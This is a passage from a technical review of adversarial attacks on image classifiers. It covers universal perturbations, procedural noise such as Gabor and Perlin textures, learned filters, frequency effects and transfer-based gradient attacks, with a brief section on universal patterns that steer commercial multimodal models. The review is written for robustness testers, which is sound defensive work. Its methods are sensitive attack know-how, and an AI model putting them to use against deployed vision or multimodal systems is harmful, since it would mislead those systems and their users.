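The method is not quite "data-free", because Mopuri and colleagues use 1,000 photographs from an unrelated collection to decide when to stop optimizing the perturbation. Most testers could easily find that many.

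GD-UAP has an advantage when the tester's photographs differ from the network's training data. The original algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fools an ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet on 78.5% of pictures using ImageNet photographs, but on only 28.2% using photographs of places. GD-UAP reaches 71.4% with the range prior alone.

In VGG-16, Mopuri and colleagues found that the relative change in activations grew steadily with depth. Later layers amplified the disturbance, which helps explain why exciting the layers changes the label. They also tested a hybrid network that starts with a scattering transform, a set of fixed rather than learned filters designed so that small input changes cause only small output changes. A range-prior pattern from VGG-13 changed 31.0% of the hybrid's answers and 39.1% of ResNet-18's. One from ResNet-18 changed 27.8% of the hybrid's and 44.7% of VGG-13's.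 The patterns therefore still transfer, though less well, to a network without learned early filters. This is only weak evidence against shared stripe detectors as the explanation for transfer, because the fixed filters are wavelets and also respond to stripes.

### A generator with a first-layer loss

Hashemi and colleagues train a network to turn random numbers into a universal pattern, using 10,000 labelled ImageNet photographs. They chose to excite only the first layer because first layers are the most alike across networks. Their loss combines that aim with ordinary misclassification:

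$$L = -\alpha\, \text{CE}\left(f(x+\delta), y\right) - (1-\alpha) \log \|A_1(x+\delta)\|_2$$

CE is the classification loss, A₁ is the average of the first layer's feature maps, and α is 0.7. This mixture fooled the source networks more often than the classification loss alone, but most of the gain came from VGG-19, where the fooling rate rose from 71.9% to 93.8%. The other three networks gained at most 2.3 points, so one poor training run could account for much of the difference.

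The transfer results are better evidence for the first-layer term. Hashemi and colleagues compared their patterns with those of GAP, an earlier generator method that lacks this term. The transfer rate from ResNet-152 to VGG-16 rose from 70.5% with GAP to 86.2% with their method, and the rate in the opposite direction rose from 30.3% to 36.3%. The two methods may differ in other ways, so the term may not account for the whole increase.

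In those figures, transfer also depends heavily on direction. VGG-16's pattern fooled ResNet-152 on 36.3% of pictures, while ResNet-152's fooled VGG-16 on 86.2%. Architectural distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain transfer on its own.

### Artificial pictures instead of photographs

Zhang and colleagues, whose brain-coral pattern appeared above, also made patterns without photographs. They used the same loss, which pushes the network's scores with the pattern away from its scores without it, but replaced the photographs with jigsaw images. Like natural pictures, these artificial patchworks are smooth within each piece and mix coarse and fine structure.

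In their 2021 comparison, every method had a budget of 10/255 and every pattern was tested on its own source. Averaged over AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, Fast Feature Fool changed 51.6% of answers, GD-UAP with the range prior 64.7%, and the jigsaw patterns 84.1%. The original algorithm with real photographs reached 82.5%. (The paper prints averages of 51.3% for Fast Feature Fool and 64.4% for GD-UAP, which don't match its own rows. The Fast Feature Fool row also contains a figure for ResNet-152, which Mopuri and Garg never tested; it is identical to GD-UAP's result without the range prior.)

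With the newer loss, real photographs average 94.2%, ten points more than jigsaw images. The gap is widest on ResNet-152, where photographs reach 90.2% and jigsaw images reach 65.4%.

However, most of the improvement over GD-UAP seems to come from the images. When Zhang and colleagues ran their loss on Gaussian noise, much as in the range prior, the average was 67.9%, only about three points above GD-UAP. Jigsaw images with pieces of one fixed size raised it to 79.4%, and varying the size added the rest of the improvement.

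### How far does the jigsaw pattern transfer?

Zhang and colleagues tested VGG-16's jigsaw pattern on four other networks. Their transfer table doesn't include random noise, so the last column below uses the baseline from Mopuri and colleagues, who drew values uniformly between −10 and 10.

| Target network | Jigsaw pattern from VGG-16 | Jigsaw pattern from the target itself | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
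| VGG-16 | 89.5% | 89.5% | 8.6% |
| VGG-19 | 76.8% | 86.8% | 8.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 49.0% | 87.6% | 10.3% |
| ResNet50 | 44.1% | not reported | not reported |
| ResNet-152 | 38.4% | 65.4% | 9.0% |

The pattern works almost as well on VGG-19, which is essentially VGG-16 with three more convolutional layers. The rate falls by half or more on the ResNets, which begin with larger filters that move two pixels at a time and have connections that carry a block's input past the block. Evidently, much of what makes the pattern work on VGG-16 is specific to the VGG design.

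The raw fooling rates overstate ResNet-152's distance from VGG-16, though, because ResNet-152 is harder to fool with any jigsaw pattern. On ResNet-152, VGG-16's pattern achieves 59% of the fooling rate of ResNet-152's own pattern. The same ratio is 56% for GoogLeNet and 89% for VGG-19. By this measure, GoogLeNet is about as far from VGG-16 as ResNet-152 is. The table covers too few target networks, and they differ in too many ways, to show which part of the design causes the differences in transfer.

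Even on ResNet-152, the borrowed pattern changes about four times as many answers as random noise. The true advantage is probably somewhat smaller, because evenly spread random noise is fainter at the same ε than optimised patterns, which tend to change many pixels by the full ε.

Scale accounts for some of the loss in transfer. The pattern suits pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. On VGG-16 itself, its rate drops from 89.5% at that size to 54.1% when the pictures are 168 pixels wide and 64.8% when they are 280 pixels wide. Zhang and colleagues then resized the pattern at random during training. This lowered the rate on VGG-16 by about three points but raised it to 57.0% on GoogLeNet, 49.3% on ResNet50 and 44.3% on ResNet-152. That would make sense if the networks respond to similar patterns at different sizes. Scale also matters to a tester who has no access to the target's internals and may not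 know how the system resizes its input.

### Universal perturbations in 2025 and 2026

Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, raised the rate for transfer from VGG-16 to ResNet-152 to 74.1%, with the same budget and still without training photographs. They noticed that different regions of a universal pattern carry different features. One whole pattern was labelled "safe", but crops from it were labelled "brain coral", "puck" and other things. Their method therefore uses the unfinished pattern as a source of training pictures. At each step it adds noise to the pattern, cuts out random regions, enlarges them to full size, and rotates, rescales or shuffles them. It then adjusts the pattern to increase activations in the source network's layers on these pictures, much as GD-UAP does, with extra weight on the pictures that the pattern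 affects least.

The training pictures include no photographs, but Lee and colleagues used ImageNet's training set to help choose the method's settings. A tester without similar data might do worse.

In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) use real photographs and vary the source network instead. Before each update of the pattern, they adjust a temporary copy of the network's weights, and then the photographs, to reduce the classification loss. The pattern must then raise the loss under these harder conditions, so it cannot depend on the exact weights of one network.

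| Method | Training photographs | VGG-16 to ResNet-152 | ResNet-152 to VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm (2016) | 10,000 | 63.4% | 47.0% |
| GD-UAP with range prior (2018) | none | 36.8% | 27.8% |
| Generator with first-layer loss (2020) | 10,000 | 36.3% | 86.2% |
| Jigsaw images (2021) | none | 38.4% | not reported |
| Self-cropped patterns (2025) | none | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| Varied source weights (2025) | 10,000 | 50.0% | 81.5% |

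The transfer rate between the same two designs ranges from 36% to 74% depending on the method, so a low rate may just mean that the tester used a poor method.

Small differences between rows mean little, because each group used its own code and possibly different trained copies of the networks. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran the original algorithm, its rate from VGG-16 to ResNet-152 was 31.3%, about half the published 63.4%. Random variation in the optimisation is a less likely cause of such gaps, at least for the newest methods, because Lee and colleagues' rate of 74.1% had a standard deviation of only 1.1 points over five runs.

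Zhang, Xu and colleagues also took patterns from vision transformers and tested them on the five convolutional networks. A pattern from ViT-B, a standard transformer, changed 54.6% of answers on average. On ResNet-152 it changed 38.3%, about the same as the pattern from AlexNet, an old convolutional network (38.9%). DeiT-B has the same architecture as ViT-B but a different training recipe, and its pattern changed only 39.5% on average, so training can matter a good deal even when the architecture is the same.

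Transfer in the other direction, from convolutional networks to vision transformers, looks weaker. Lee and colleagues report that their patterns have limited success on transformers, and *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) cites several recent studies with similar findings. One possible reason is that transformers are sensitive to different patterns. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), perturbations computed for single pictures on a transformer looked like a grid or checkerboard, perhaps because the network cuts its input into square patches. Stripes from a convolutional filter would not necessarily line up with such a grid. The transformer also required a larger perturbation budget than convolutional networks did to reach similar fooling rates.

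Recent work has also moved on from ImageNet classifiers. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) takes universal patterns from a single network, CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. *LAMP* (2026) learns them on public pre-trained models to test language models that accept several pictures at once. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) sets a harder task, in which one pattern must steer a commercial model's reading of any picture towards a chosen target. Its method's success rate on new pictures was 23.7% higher than that of the best earlier universal method on GPT-4o and 19.9% higher on Gemini 2.0. Newer models have since replaced both, and it is an open question whether the same patterns would work on them.

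## Does filter-shaped noise cause more errors than random noise of the same size?

The stripes and edges that Khrulkov and Oseledets computed from early layers are simple enough to draw from a formula, without a network. On convolutional networks, such patterns change roughly two to four times as many answers as random noise of the same size. However, a pattern made by running a plain edge filter over the photograph changes only about as many answers as random noise. It is still unclear whether the shape of a network's filters matters, or only the width of the stripes.

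### Gabor noise

In their 2018 paper, Co and colleagues write the Gabor kernel, the short run of fading stripes that resembles many first-layer filters, as

$$g(x,y) = \exp\left(-\pi\sigma^2 r^2\right)\cos\left(\frac{2\pi t}{\lambda}\right), \qquad r^2 = x^2 + y^2, \quad t = x\cos\omega + y\sin\omega$$

Here r is the distance from the kernel's centre, and t is the distance measured along the direction ω. The cosine draws stripes that repeat every λ pixels in that direction. The first factor makes them fade with distance from the centre, and σ controls how quickly. Gabor noise adds up copies of this kernel, with weights wᵢ, at random points (xᵢ, yᵢ) scattered sparsely over the picture:

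$$G(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, g(x-x_i,\, y-y_i)$$

(Taken literally, the formula shrinks the kernel to a single pixel at σ = 1.5, the smallest value in the 2019 experiment. The text calls σ the width, so the code presumably treats it as a width in pixels. The 2019 paper also multiplies by λ where this formula divides by it, yet describes λ as the thickness of the bands.)

For the 2019 experiment, Co and colleagues gave every copy within a pattern the same weight and parameters, so each pattern had stripes of one thickness and direction. They also evened out the contrast, so the stripes varied between the same lowest and highest values across the whole picture. They generated 1,000 of these patterns with random parameters and 1,000 patterns of random noise, and added each pattern to 5,000 ImageNet photographs at ε = 12.

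| Network | Gabor noise, median fooling rate | Middle half of the Gabor patterns | Random noise, median fooling rate | Ratio of medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 55.5% | 49.3–61.5% | 21.0% | 2.6 |
| ResNet50 | 46.8% | 44.3–50.1% | 25.8% | 1.8 |
| Inception v3 | 34.9% | 32.8–36.9% | 13.2% | 2.6 |

This advantage can't come from the Gabor noise being larger, because the random noise changes every value by the full 12 and the Gabor patterns are no larger than that.

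The difference in colour is a more serious worry. The Gabor formula gives one value for each position, which presumably goes into all three colour channels, whereas the random noise is drawn separately for each channel. In a filter that weights the three channels equally, three identical changes add up to 3 times a single change, but three independent changes typically add up to only √3, or about 1.7, times. Some of the Gabor noise's advantage may therefore come from its being grey rather than striped. Random grey noise would have been a useful second baseline.

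ResNet50 is more sensitive than VGG-19 to random noise but less sensitive to Gabor noise. A tester who used only random noise would therefore wrongly expect VGG-19 to handle Gabor noise's stripes better. The choice of noise can also affect how robust a training method appears. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) reports that one method, which prepares a model for small shifts in its data, works relatively well against Gaussian noise but poorly against Perlin noise, a smooth texture. The suggested reason is that the method doesn't account for patterns in which distant pixels vary together.

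Co and colleagues also found that the ten Gabor patterns that worked best on VGG-19 changed 69.7% to 71.4% of its answers. The same ten changed 50.7% to 53.4% of ResNet50's answers and 37.9% to 39.4% of Inception v3's. They ranked in the top quarter of patterns on both of these networks, so a ranking made on one network is useful on another.

But the gain from the ranking is small. Choosing patterns on VGG-19 added 3 to 7 percentage points over a typical Gabor pattern on the other two networks. Switching from random noise to a typical Gabor pattern, which requires no source network, had already added 21 or 22 points.

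Gabor noise also affects many photographs that random noise does not. For each photograph, Co and colleagues counted how many of the 1,000 patterns changed its label. For the median photograph, 0.0% of the random-noise patterns did so on all three networks, compared with 60.2% of the Gabor patterns on VGG-19, 45.1% on ResNet50 and 19.8% on Inception v3. Random noise evidently changes the labels of the same minority of photographs each time, so testing with more of it uncovers few new failures.

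### Perlin noise and other textures

Perlin noise comes from computer graphics, where film-makers use it for natural-looking textures. The method lays a square grid over the picture and gives each grid point a random direction. For each of the four grid points around a pixel, it takes the dot product of the point's direction and the offset from the point to the pixel. It then blends the four results smoothly, which produces values that rise and fall gradually across the picture.

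Co and colleagues add up to four layers of such hills, each twice as fine as the one before, and pass the total S(x, y) through a sine:

$$G(x,y) = \sin\left(2\pi\phi\, S(x,y)\right)$$

The sine turns the slopes into winding bands, like the contour lines on a map. A larger φ gives thinner bands.

A 2018 test of Perlin and Gabor noise at ε = 16 measured error rates instead of fooling rates. On Inception v3, the median error rate was 57.7% with Perlin noise and 49.1% with Gabor noise, compared with 27.0% with random noise and 22.3% with no noise.

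Error rates vary widely between patterns, though. The weakest Gabor pattern left Inception v3 with an error rate of 24.7%, lower than with any of the 10,000 random-noise patterns, so stripes don't guarantee more errors. The strongest Perlin pattern produced an error rate of 73.2%. It also raised the error rate from 29.4% to 86.7% on VGG-19 and from 25.9% to 77.4% on ResNet50. On an adversarially trained version of a larger Inception network, it raised the rate from 20.1% to only 45.9%. The adversarial training used gradient-based attacks, and it seems to have given partial protection against a texture it never included.

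The textures also cause errors in object detection. YOLO v3 is a network that locates and labels each object in a picture. Co and colleagues added their patterns to 1,000 photographs from COCO, a collection with 80 kinds of object. Three quarters of the Perlin patterns at least halved YOLO's mean average precision, a score for how well it locates and labels objects. In some cases, the network detected fewer people than before. Nobody had tuned the patterns to YOLO, and its training data and design differ from those of the ImageNet classifiers.

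Most of these textures don't push a network towards one wrong answer, unlike the universal perturbation that made VGG-16 label 90.1% of pictures "brain coral". For about 90% of the Gabor patterns, the most common wrong label covered at most 9% of the pictures. Co and colleagues take this as a sign that the textures disturb general, low-level features rather than those of a particular class. But Perlin noise often produces "brain coral", an object with winding ridges much like Perlin bands. With the strongest Gabor pattern on Inception v3, 37.8% of the wrong labels were "window screen".

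Textures without stripes can also cause errors. *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2021) tests two more textures from computer graphics. Simplex noise is a variant of Perlin noise on a triangular grid. Worley noise scatters random points over the picture and sets each pixel's brightness by its distance to the nearest point, which creates a pattern of cells. The error rates below are for a budget of about 12 and all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. The last network comes from an automated search over designs.

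| Network | Simplex noise (four-dimensional version) | Worley noise (100 points) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 61.2% | 62.1% |
| ResNet50 | 54.3% | 61.6% |
| Inception v3 | 50.7% | 63.4% |
| Network from automated search | 36.2% | 41.8% |

These rates again include pictures that the networks get wrong without noise. Worley noise is at least as effective as Simplex noise on all four networks, even though its cells don't look much like a Gabor filter. It may activate edge detectors along the creases where neighbouring cells meet.

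Yan and colleagues also compare their textures with universal perturbations taken from networks, testing both on VGG-19 at a budget of about 10. The two textures change 55.2% and 56.0% of its answers, while patterns made with GD-UAP, which excites a source network's layers, change 40.9% to 54.3%. On this evidence, a tester would gain nothing by taking the pattern from a network. However, two of the table's GD-UAP figures for GoogLeNet as the source are identical to those for VGG-19 and VGG-16, which suggests a copying error, and GD-UAP is now one of the weaker methods. The jigsaw pattern from VGG-16, for example, changed 76.8% of VGG-19's answers at the same budget.

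### Running a filter over the photograph

The methods so far add a pattern that doesn't depend on the photograph. Warnecke and Rieck instead run a filter over the photograph and add the result, so the perturbation follows the picture's edges and textures. Earlier work had found that saliency maps, which mark the pixels that contributed most to a network's answer, look much like the output of an edge detector and, under certain conditions, equal the network's gradient. Warnecke and Rieck reasoned that if edges resemble the gradient, an edge filter might serve as a crude gradient attack without any access to the network.

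The simplest version uses the Sobel filter. It combines the responses of the two Sobel grids, one for each direction, into a single edge strength:

$$S(x) = \sqrt{(x * K_x)^2 + (x * K_y)^2}$$

The star means sliding the grid over the picture. Warnecke and Rieck subtract a multiple of S(x) from the photograph, which darkens it along the edges. (Adding the edges works nearly as well.) They compare the result with Gaussian noise at the same PSNR. The Gaussian noise caused errors more often than the Sobel filter in VGG-13, equally often in ResNet50, and slightly less often in Inception v3.

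Plain edges have no advantage over noise, which leaves little support for the idea that edges approximate the gradient. Warnecke and Rieck advise some caution because the noise changes every pixel, while the edge filter changes only a small part of the image.

The random-noise baseline is also unusual because, to match the Sobel perturbation, it only darkens the image. The absolute value of the noise is subtracted from the image, so the average change is not zero, and 2/π, or 64%, of the noise's mean squared size is uniform darkening. At a PSNR of 20 dB, the whole picture gets darker by about 20 levels, with random variation of only about 15 levels. Classifiers tend to tolerate mild darkening, so ordinary noise, which both brightens and darkens, might have exceeded the Sobel filter's error rate by a wider margin.

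### Learning the filter

The results improve a great deal when Warnecke and Rieck let a source network determine the filter's weights. They look for the filter k that solves

$$\min_{k}\; -\sum_{x} \ell\left(x + x*k,\; f(x),\; \theta\right) + c\,\|k\|_2^2$$

Here f(x) is the network's label for the unaltered photograph, and θ is the network's weights. The loss ℓ grows as the network's output moves away from that label, so minimising its negative makes the label change. The second term penalises large filter weights, and a larger c gives a fainter perturbation. The filter has one 3 × 3 grid for each colour channel, or 27 weights in total. Optimising it requires the source network's gradients, but applying the finished filter to a new photograph takes a single pass.

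One grid learned on ResNet50, with its weights divided by the largest absolute value, has a centre weight of −1.00. The four weights directly beside the centre are 0.80 or 0.81, and the corner weights lie between −0.54 and −0.51. The weights add up to 0.10, so the grid hardly responds to an even surface. In a fine checkerboard, pixels are alternately a above and a below the average brightness. When the grid is centred on a bright pixel, its centre and corners lie on bright pixels and the other four weights lie on dark ones, which gives a response of −6.3a. For alternating bright and dark columns, the response is only 1.1a. Adding the filter's output to a photograph therefore weakens its finest checkerboard-like detail, or reverses it if the filter is strong enough. Warnecke and Rieck note that the grid resembles the Laplacian of Gaussian, a standard filter that responds to spots and edges,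 but they have no explanation for how it fools the networks.

They trained filters on different numbers of photographs and tested them on 5,000 others at 20 dB, a considerably stronger perturbation than the Gabor noise. Warnecke and Rieck report these success rates, each for a filter tested on the network it was trained against:

| Network and filter size | 100 training pictures | 1,000 | 3,000 |
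|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, 3 × 3 | 56% | 75% | 80% |
| ResNet50, 3 × 3 | 18% | 46% | 51% |
| Inception v3, 3 × 3 | 10% | 32% | 31% |
| VGG-13, 5 × 5 | 77% | 92% | 94% |
| ResNet50, 5 × 5 | 50% | 69% | 68% |
| Inception v3, 5 × 5 | 28% | 45% | 48% |

With 1,000 pictures, the small learned filters are about two to three times as effective as the Sobel filter. On ResNet50 and Inception v3, the Sobel filter was about as effective as the one-sided noise, so the learned filters are probably more effective than noise by a similar factor. This comparison is indirect because the learned filters' rates have no noise baseline of their own. With only 100 pictures, the small filters for ResNet50 and Inception v3 seem no better than the Sobel filter.

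Warnecke and Rieck measured transfer by applying each 3 × 3 filter to the other two networks. The next table gives each filter's success as a percentage of the success of the target network's own filter.

| Filter learned on | VGG-13, 20 dB | ResNet50, 20 dB | Inception v3, 20 dB | VGG-13, 30 dB | ResNet50, 30 dB | Inception v3, 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 100% | 102% | 96% | 100% | 98% | 102% |
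| ResNet50 | 93% | 100% | 82% | 50% | 100% | 51% |
| Inception v3 | 86% | 69% | 100% | 91% | 75% | 100% |

VGG-13's filter loses almost none of its effect on the other networks. On ResNet50 it has 102% of the effect of ResNet50's own filter, but it was also slightly stronger (19.9 dB against 20.3 dB), so this doesn't show that it works better there. ResNet50's filter keeps most of its effect on other networks at 20 dB but only half at 30 dB, where the perturbation is about a third as large. Testers who need faint perturbations should therefore check transfer at the strength they intend to use.

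If these are the filters trained on 3,000 pictures, VGG-13's filter changes about 52% of ResNet50's answers and 30% of Inception v3's. (By the same calculation, Inception v3's filter changes 35% of ResNet50's answers and 31% of Inception v3's own. The paper's text describes the first of these rates as almost three times the second, which its tables don't support.)

These filters transfer much better than the patterns computed from whole layers, which often lost half their effect between VGG and ResNet designs. Warnecke and Rieck attribute this to the filters' small size, because 27 weights can encode little that is specific to one network. Most of the perturbation's structure also comes from the photograph. A learned filter only determines which of the photograph's details to strengthen, weaken or reverse, and every network has to use the same details.

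The wrong labels fit the idea that perturbations carry features. When a 5 × 5 filter fooled ResNet50 at 30 dB, the new label was "window screen" in 39.1% of cases, the same label that the strongest Gabor pattern tended to produce on Inception v3. A window screen is a fine mesh, and a filter that acts on fine detail could easily leave a similar pattern in the image. At 20 dB, however, the most common label was "swing", at 20.1%, and none of the top five labels was in the top five at 30 dB. The perturbation's strength therefore seems to affect which features it brings out.

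*Noise is inside me!* (Agarwal et al., 2020) derives its noise from natural filters, meaning conventional image filters that weren't optimised against a network. Warnecke and Rieck group this method with attacks that blur the image, and state that blurring causes errors but is less effective than their learned filters at the same PSNR. Their main experiments don't include blur, so the comparison with Sobel remains the best evidence that learned filters have an advantage over conventional ones.

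### Does the shape matter, or only the spatial frequency?

A Gabor pattern has a shape and a spatial frequency, which is the number of stripes that fit into a given width. Random noise spreads its strength evenly over all frequencies. Perhaps networks are just sensitive to certain frequencies, and any pattern concentrated at those frequencies would cause more errors than random noise, regardless of its shape.

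Tsuzuku and Sato give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let e be a wave of frequency u that covers the whole picture, and slide a filter w over it. At every position the filter meets the same wave, only shifted, so the output is again a wave of that frequency:

$$w * e_u = \hat{w}(u)\, e_u$$

The filter's Fourier transform at frequency u, ŵ(u), determines how much the filter amplifies the wave. Each later filter multiplies the wave by another number. The input change of a given Euclidean length that disturbs the final output most is therefore a single wave, at the frequency the layers together amplify most. With several colour channels, that wave also has a particular mix of colours.

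Tsuzuku and Sato prove this for layers that move one pixel at a time, with or without normalisation and connections that skip layers. If a layer moves several pixels at a time, a few frequencies mix. The proof also assumes that the picture wraps around at its borders and the network is entirely linear, so it is only a guide to how real networks behave.

The experiments agree with it fairly well. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, random noise changed 5% to 8% of the answers of four convolutional networks, while the best wave for each network changed 51% to 82%. Tsuzuku and Sato also changed one pixel at a time by the full brightness range, which almost never fooled the networks. Most of the multilayer perceptrons they tested, which connect every pixel to every unit instead of sliding filters over the picture, were not especially sensitive to any frequency. The sensitivity therefore seems to come from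 convolution and not from the photographs alone.

Some convolutional networks resist waves. For three of the four networks tested on pictures of handwritten digits, the most effective wave at ε = 30 changed less than 0.5% of the answers. Tsuzuku and Sato suspect that networks pick out the true signal better here because the digits are so uniform and easy.

On ImageNet, middle frequencies were the most harmful. A single wave at ε = 10, which has no shape apart from its frequency and direction, achieved between 66% and 78% of the fooling rate of the best ready-made universal perturbation for each of the four networks. Those universal perturbations also have most of their strength at low and middle frequencies, so a large part of their effect may come from their frequencies. The remaining quarter or third could come from shape or from a combination of several frequencies.

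In the 2018 experiments with Gabor noise, Co and colleagues correlated the parameters of each pattern with its error rate. Wider stripes tended to cause more errors. The stripe width λ had a correlation of at least 0.52 on all five networks, and 0.90 on the adversarially trained one. The fading, the direction and the number of directions in a pattern had correlations of 0.16 or less. This suggests that frequency matters most, but linear correlation is a poor test for direction. For instance, if vertical and horizontal stripes both caused more errors than diagonal ones, the correlation could still be near zero.

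For Perlin noise, the correlation was reversed, and thinner bands caused more errors on the networks without adversarial training. Both results could hold if bands of middle width cause the most errors, and Perlin noise mostly has wider bands than that while the other texture mostly has thinner ones. Co and colleagues conclude only that the two kinds of noise have different characteristics.

The range of harmful frequencies also varies from case to case. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) restricts universal perturbations to chosen frequency bands. A combination of middle and high frequencies reached a fooling rate of 91.7% on ImageNet, and the rate generally rose as more bands were allowed. High frequencies can evidently help fool a network once the pattern is optimised for it. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023)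 finds that the frequencies of gradient-based perturbations depend on both the dataset and the model. On CIFAR-10, the high-frequency part of these perturbations lowered accuracy more than a low-frequency part of the same bandwidth.

The frequency of the noise may matter less in current vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) added random noise at low frequencies only, high frequencies only, or all frequencies, and averaged the results over 400 samples. All three changed the models' answers about equally often. The test had no separate middle band, where the ImageNet classifiers were most sensitive, so the models could still be more sensitive there. But the results suggest that testers can't assume stripes that cause more errors than random noise on ResNet50 will also do so on a vision-language model.

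### A control with scrambled phase

The way to separate shape from frequency is to compare a pattern with a scrambled copy that has the same frequencies in the same strengths. The Fourier transform describes any pattern δ as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. Edges and other recognisable shapes arise where many waves line up. The control keeps every magnitude and replaces the phases with random ones:

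$$\delta' = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\left(|\mathcal{F}(\delta)|\, e^{i\varphi}\right)$$

Here 𝓕 is the Fourier transform and φ is now the random phases, chosen so that the result contains only real numbers. The copy has stripes and blotches of the same widths and directions as the original, but not the same shapes.

It is possible to work out what a single filter would do with the two patterns. For a grey picture of N × N pixels that wraps around at the borders, the filter's total squared response is

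$$\|w * \delta\|_2^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_u |\hat{w}(u)|^2\, |\hat{\delta}(u)|^2$$

The filter's total response over the picture doesn't depend on the phases, so it is the same for the original and the scrambled copy, even if δ consists of copies of w itself. In that case, the original produces a few strong peaks where the shapes match, while the scrambled copy produces many moderate responses. Any difference in fooling rate must come from later steps that treat peaks differently, such as setting negative responses to zero, keeping only the largest response in a neighbourhood, or combining several filters to detect a more complex shape.

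Phase scrambling is a pointless control for the waves of Tsuzuku and Sato, because scrambling the phase of a single wave only shifts it. It would probably reveal little about Gabor noise either. Gabor kernels sit at random points, so their phases are already close to random, and a scrambled copy would look much like another draw of the same noise. The success of Gabor noise therefore shows that frequency and direction matter, but not that the exact shape of a Gabor filter does. Perlin bands and Worley cells would make better tests, because their contours and creases depend on how their component waves line up.

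Scrambling changes how the noise's values are distributed, which would make a careless comparison unfair. If every value of the original is plus or minus ε, the scrambled values roughly follow a bell curve, whose rare extremes in a picture of this size are about four times the typical deviation. Scaling the copy so that its extremes fit within ε makes it about 12 dB fainter than the original, and that alone would make it fool fewer networks.

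The iterative amplitude-adjusted Fourier transform (IAAFT) fixes this. After scrambling, it gives the brightest pixel in the copy the highest value from the original, the second brightest the second highest, and so on. This changes the Fourier magnitudes a little, so the procedure restores them and repeats both steps until the copy nearly matches the original in both magnitudes and pixel values. In a colour picture, all three channels should also receive the same random shifts, because otherwise grey stripes would turn into coloured ones.

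*SpectralCanary* (2026) uses this control to test a method that hides a faint trace in a collection of pictures, so that the owner can later detect whether somebody trained an image generator on them. The trace comes from a picture of fruit, and the control is an IAAFT copy with the same colour values and nearly the same frequencies. Detection was still substantial with the control, whether all the pictures shared one copy or each had a fresh one. The natural shapes improved detection when the test allowed very few false alarms, but they weren't necessary. Frequencies accounted for much of the detection, though training a generator on a trace is very different from fooling a classifier with one.

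No published study appears to have added the raw filters of one network to another network's inputs and compared them with phase-scrambled copies. The experiment would take little compute. A tester could tile each 7 × 7 filter from ResNet50's first layer across an image, scale the result to ε = 10, and use IAAFT to make a phase-scrambled copy. The tester would add the original pattern, the scrambled copy, and random noise of the same PSNR separately to the same photographs, and record how often VGG-16's prediction changes. The difference in that rate between random noise and the scrambled copy would measure the effect of frequency, and the difference between the scrambled copy and the original would measure the effect of shape. Repeating the test with filters from an untrained ResNet50 would show how much the results depend on ResNet50's training.

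If the scrambled copies worked as well as the originals, the only useful information in the source network's filters would be which stripe widths, directions and colours to try. A tester could then get much the same result by trying a few dozen waves.

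## How does borrowed structure compare with gradient-based attacks?

Researchers have tested all the main kinds of perturbation on Inception v3 at a budget of ε = 16. In *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues used the network's own gradients to make it mislabel practically every picture. Gradients from another network are far less effective when used naively. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) computed attacks on ResNet50 and applied them to Inception v3. A simple iterative attack caused errors on 17.7% of the pictures, and the best attack in their benchmark did so on 98.7%.

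Fixed textures such as Perlin noise, which needs no network, do better than a naive attack from a source network and much worse than the best current one. Co and colleagues measured a median error rate of 57.7% for Perlin noise, which means that a typical pattern changed at least 45% of the labels that were correct without noise. The groups used different pictures and possibly different copies of the network, but the gaps are large.

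### Why a stronger attack can transfer worse

Written as a formula, each step of the iterative attack, with step size α, is

$$x_{t+1} = \text{clip}_\varepsilon\left(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\right)$$

Wang, Ge and colleagues used ten attack steps. The table shows how often each attack, computed on ResNet50 with ε = 16, made a network mislabel a picture. ViT and Swin are vision transformers.

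| Attack computed on ResNet50 | ResNet50 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Ten small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Search for flat regions (MEF) | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| Randomly resized inputs (DIM) | 98.7% | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
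| Shuffled and rotated blocks (BSR) | 99.0% | 96.8% | 90.8% | 54.3% | 84.7% |
| Intermediate features (BFA) | 98.4% | 94.1% | 84.8% | 52.7% | 82.3% |
| Random transformations and perturbations (OPS) | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

An attack that takes ten small gradient steps on ResNet50 fools that network twice as often as an attack that takes one large step, but it fools every other network less often. The small steps follow details of ResNet50's loss that other networks don't share. Researchers call this overfitting to the source network, by analogy with a network that memorises its training pictures.

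Momentum is the simplest remedy. The attack keeps a running total of the gradients and follows the sign of the total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}$$

Suppose μ = 1 and the scaled gradient for one pixel value is +1, +1 and −1 over three steps. The plain attack moves the value up, up and then down. With momentum, the running totals are 1, 2 and 1, so the value goes up all three times. Momentum therefore reduces the influence of directions that reverse from step to step, which are more likely to be quirks of the source network.

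Other attacks look for a flat region of the loss, where further small changes to the picture don't undo the damage. One version maximises the loss at the worst nearby point:

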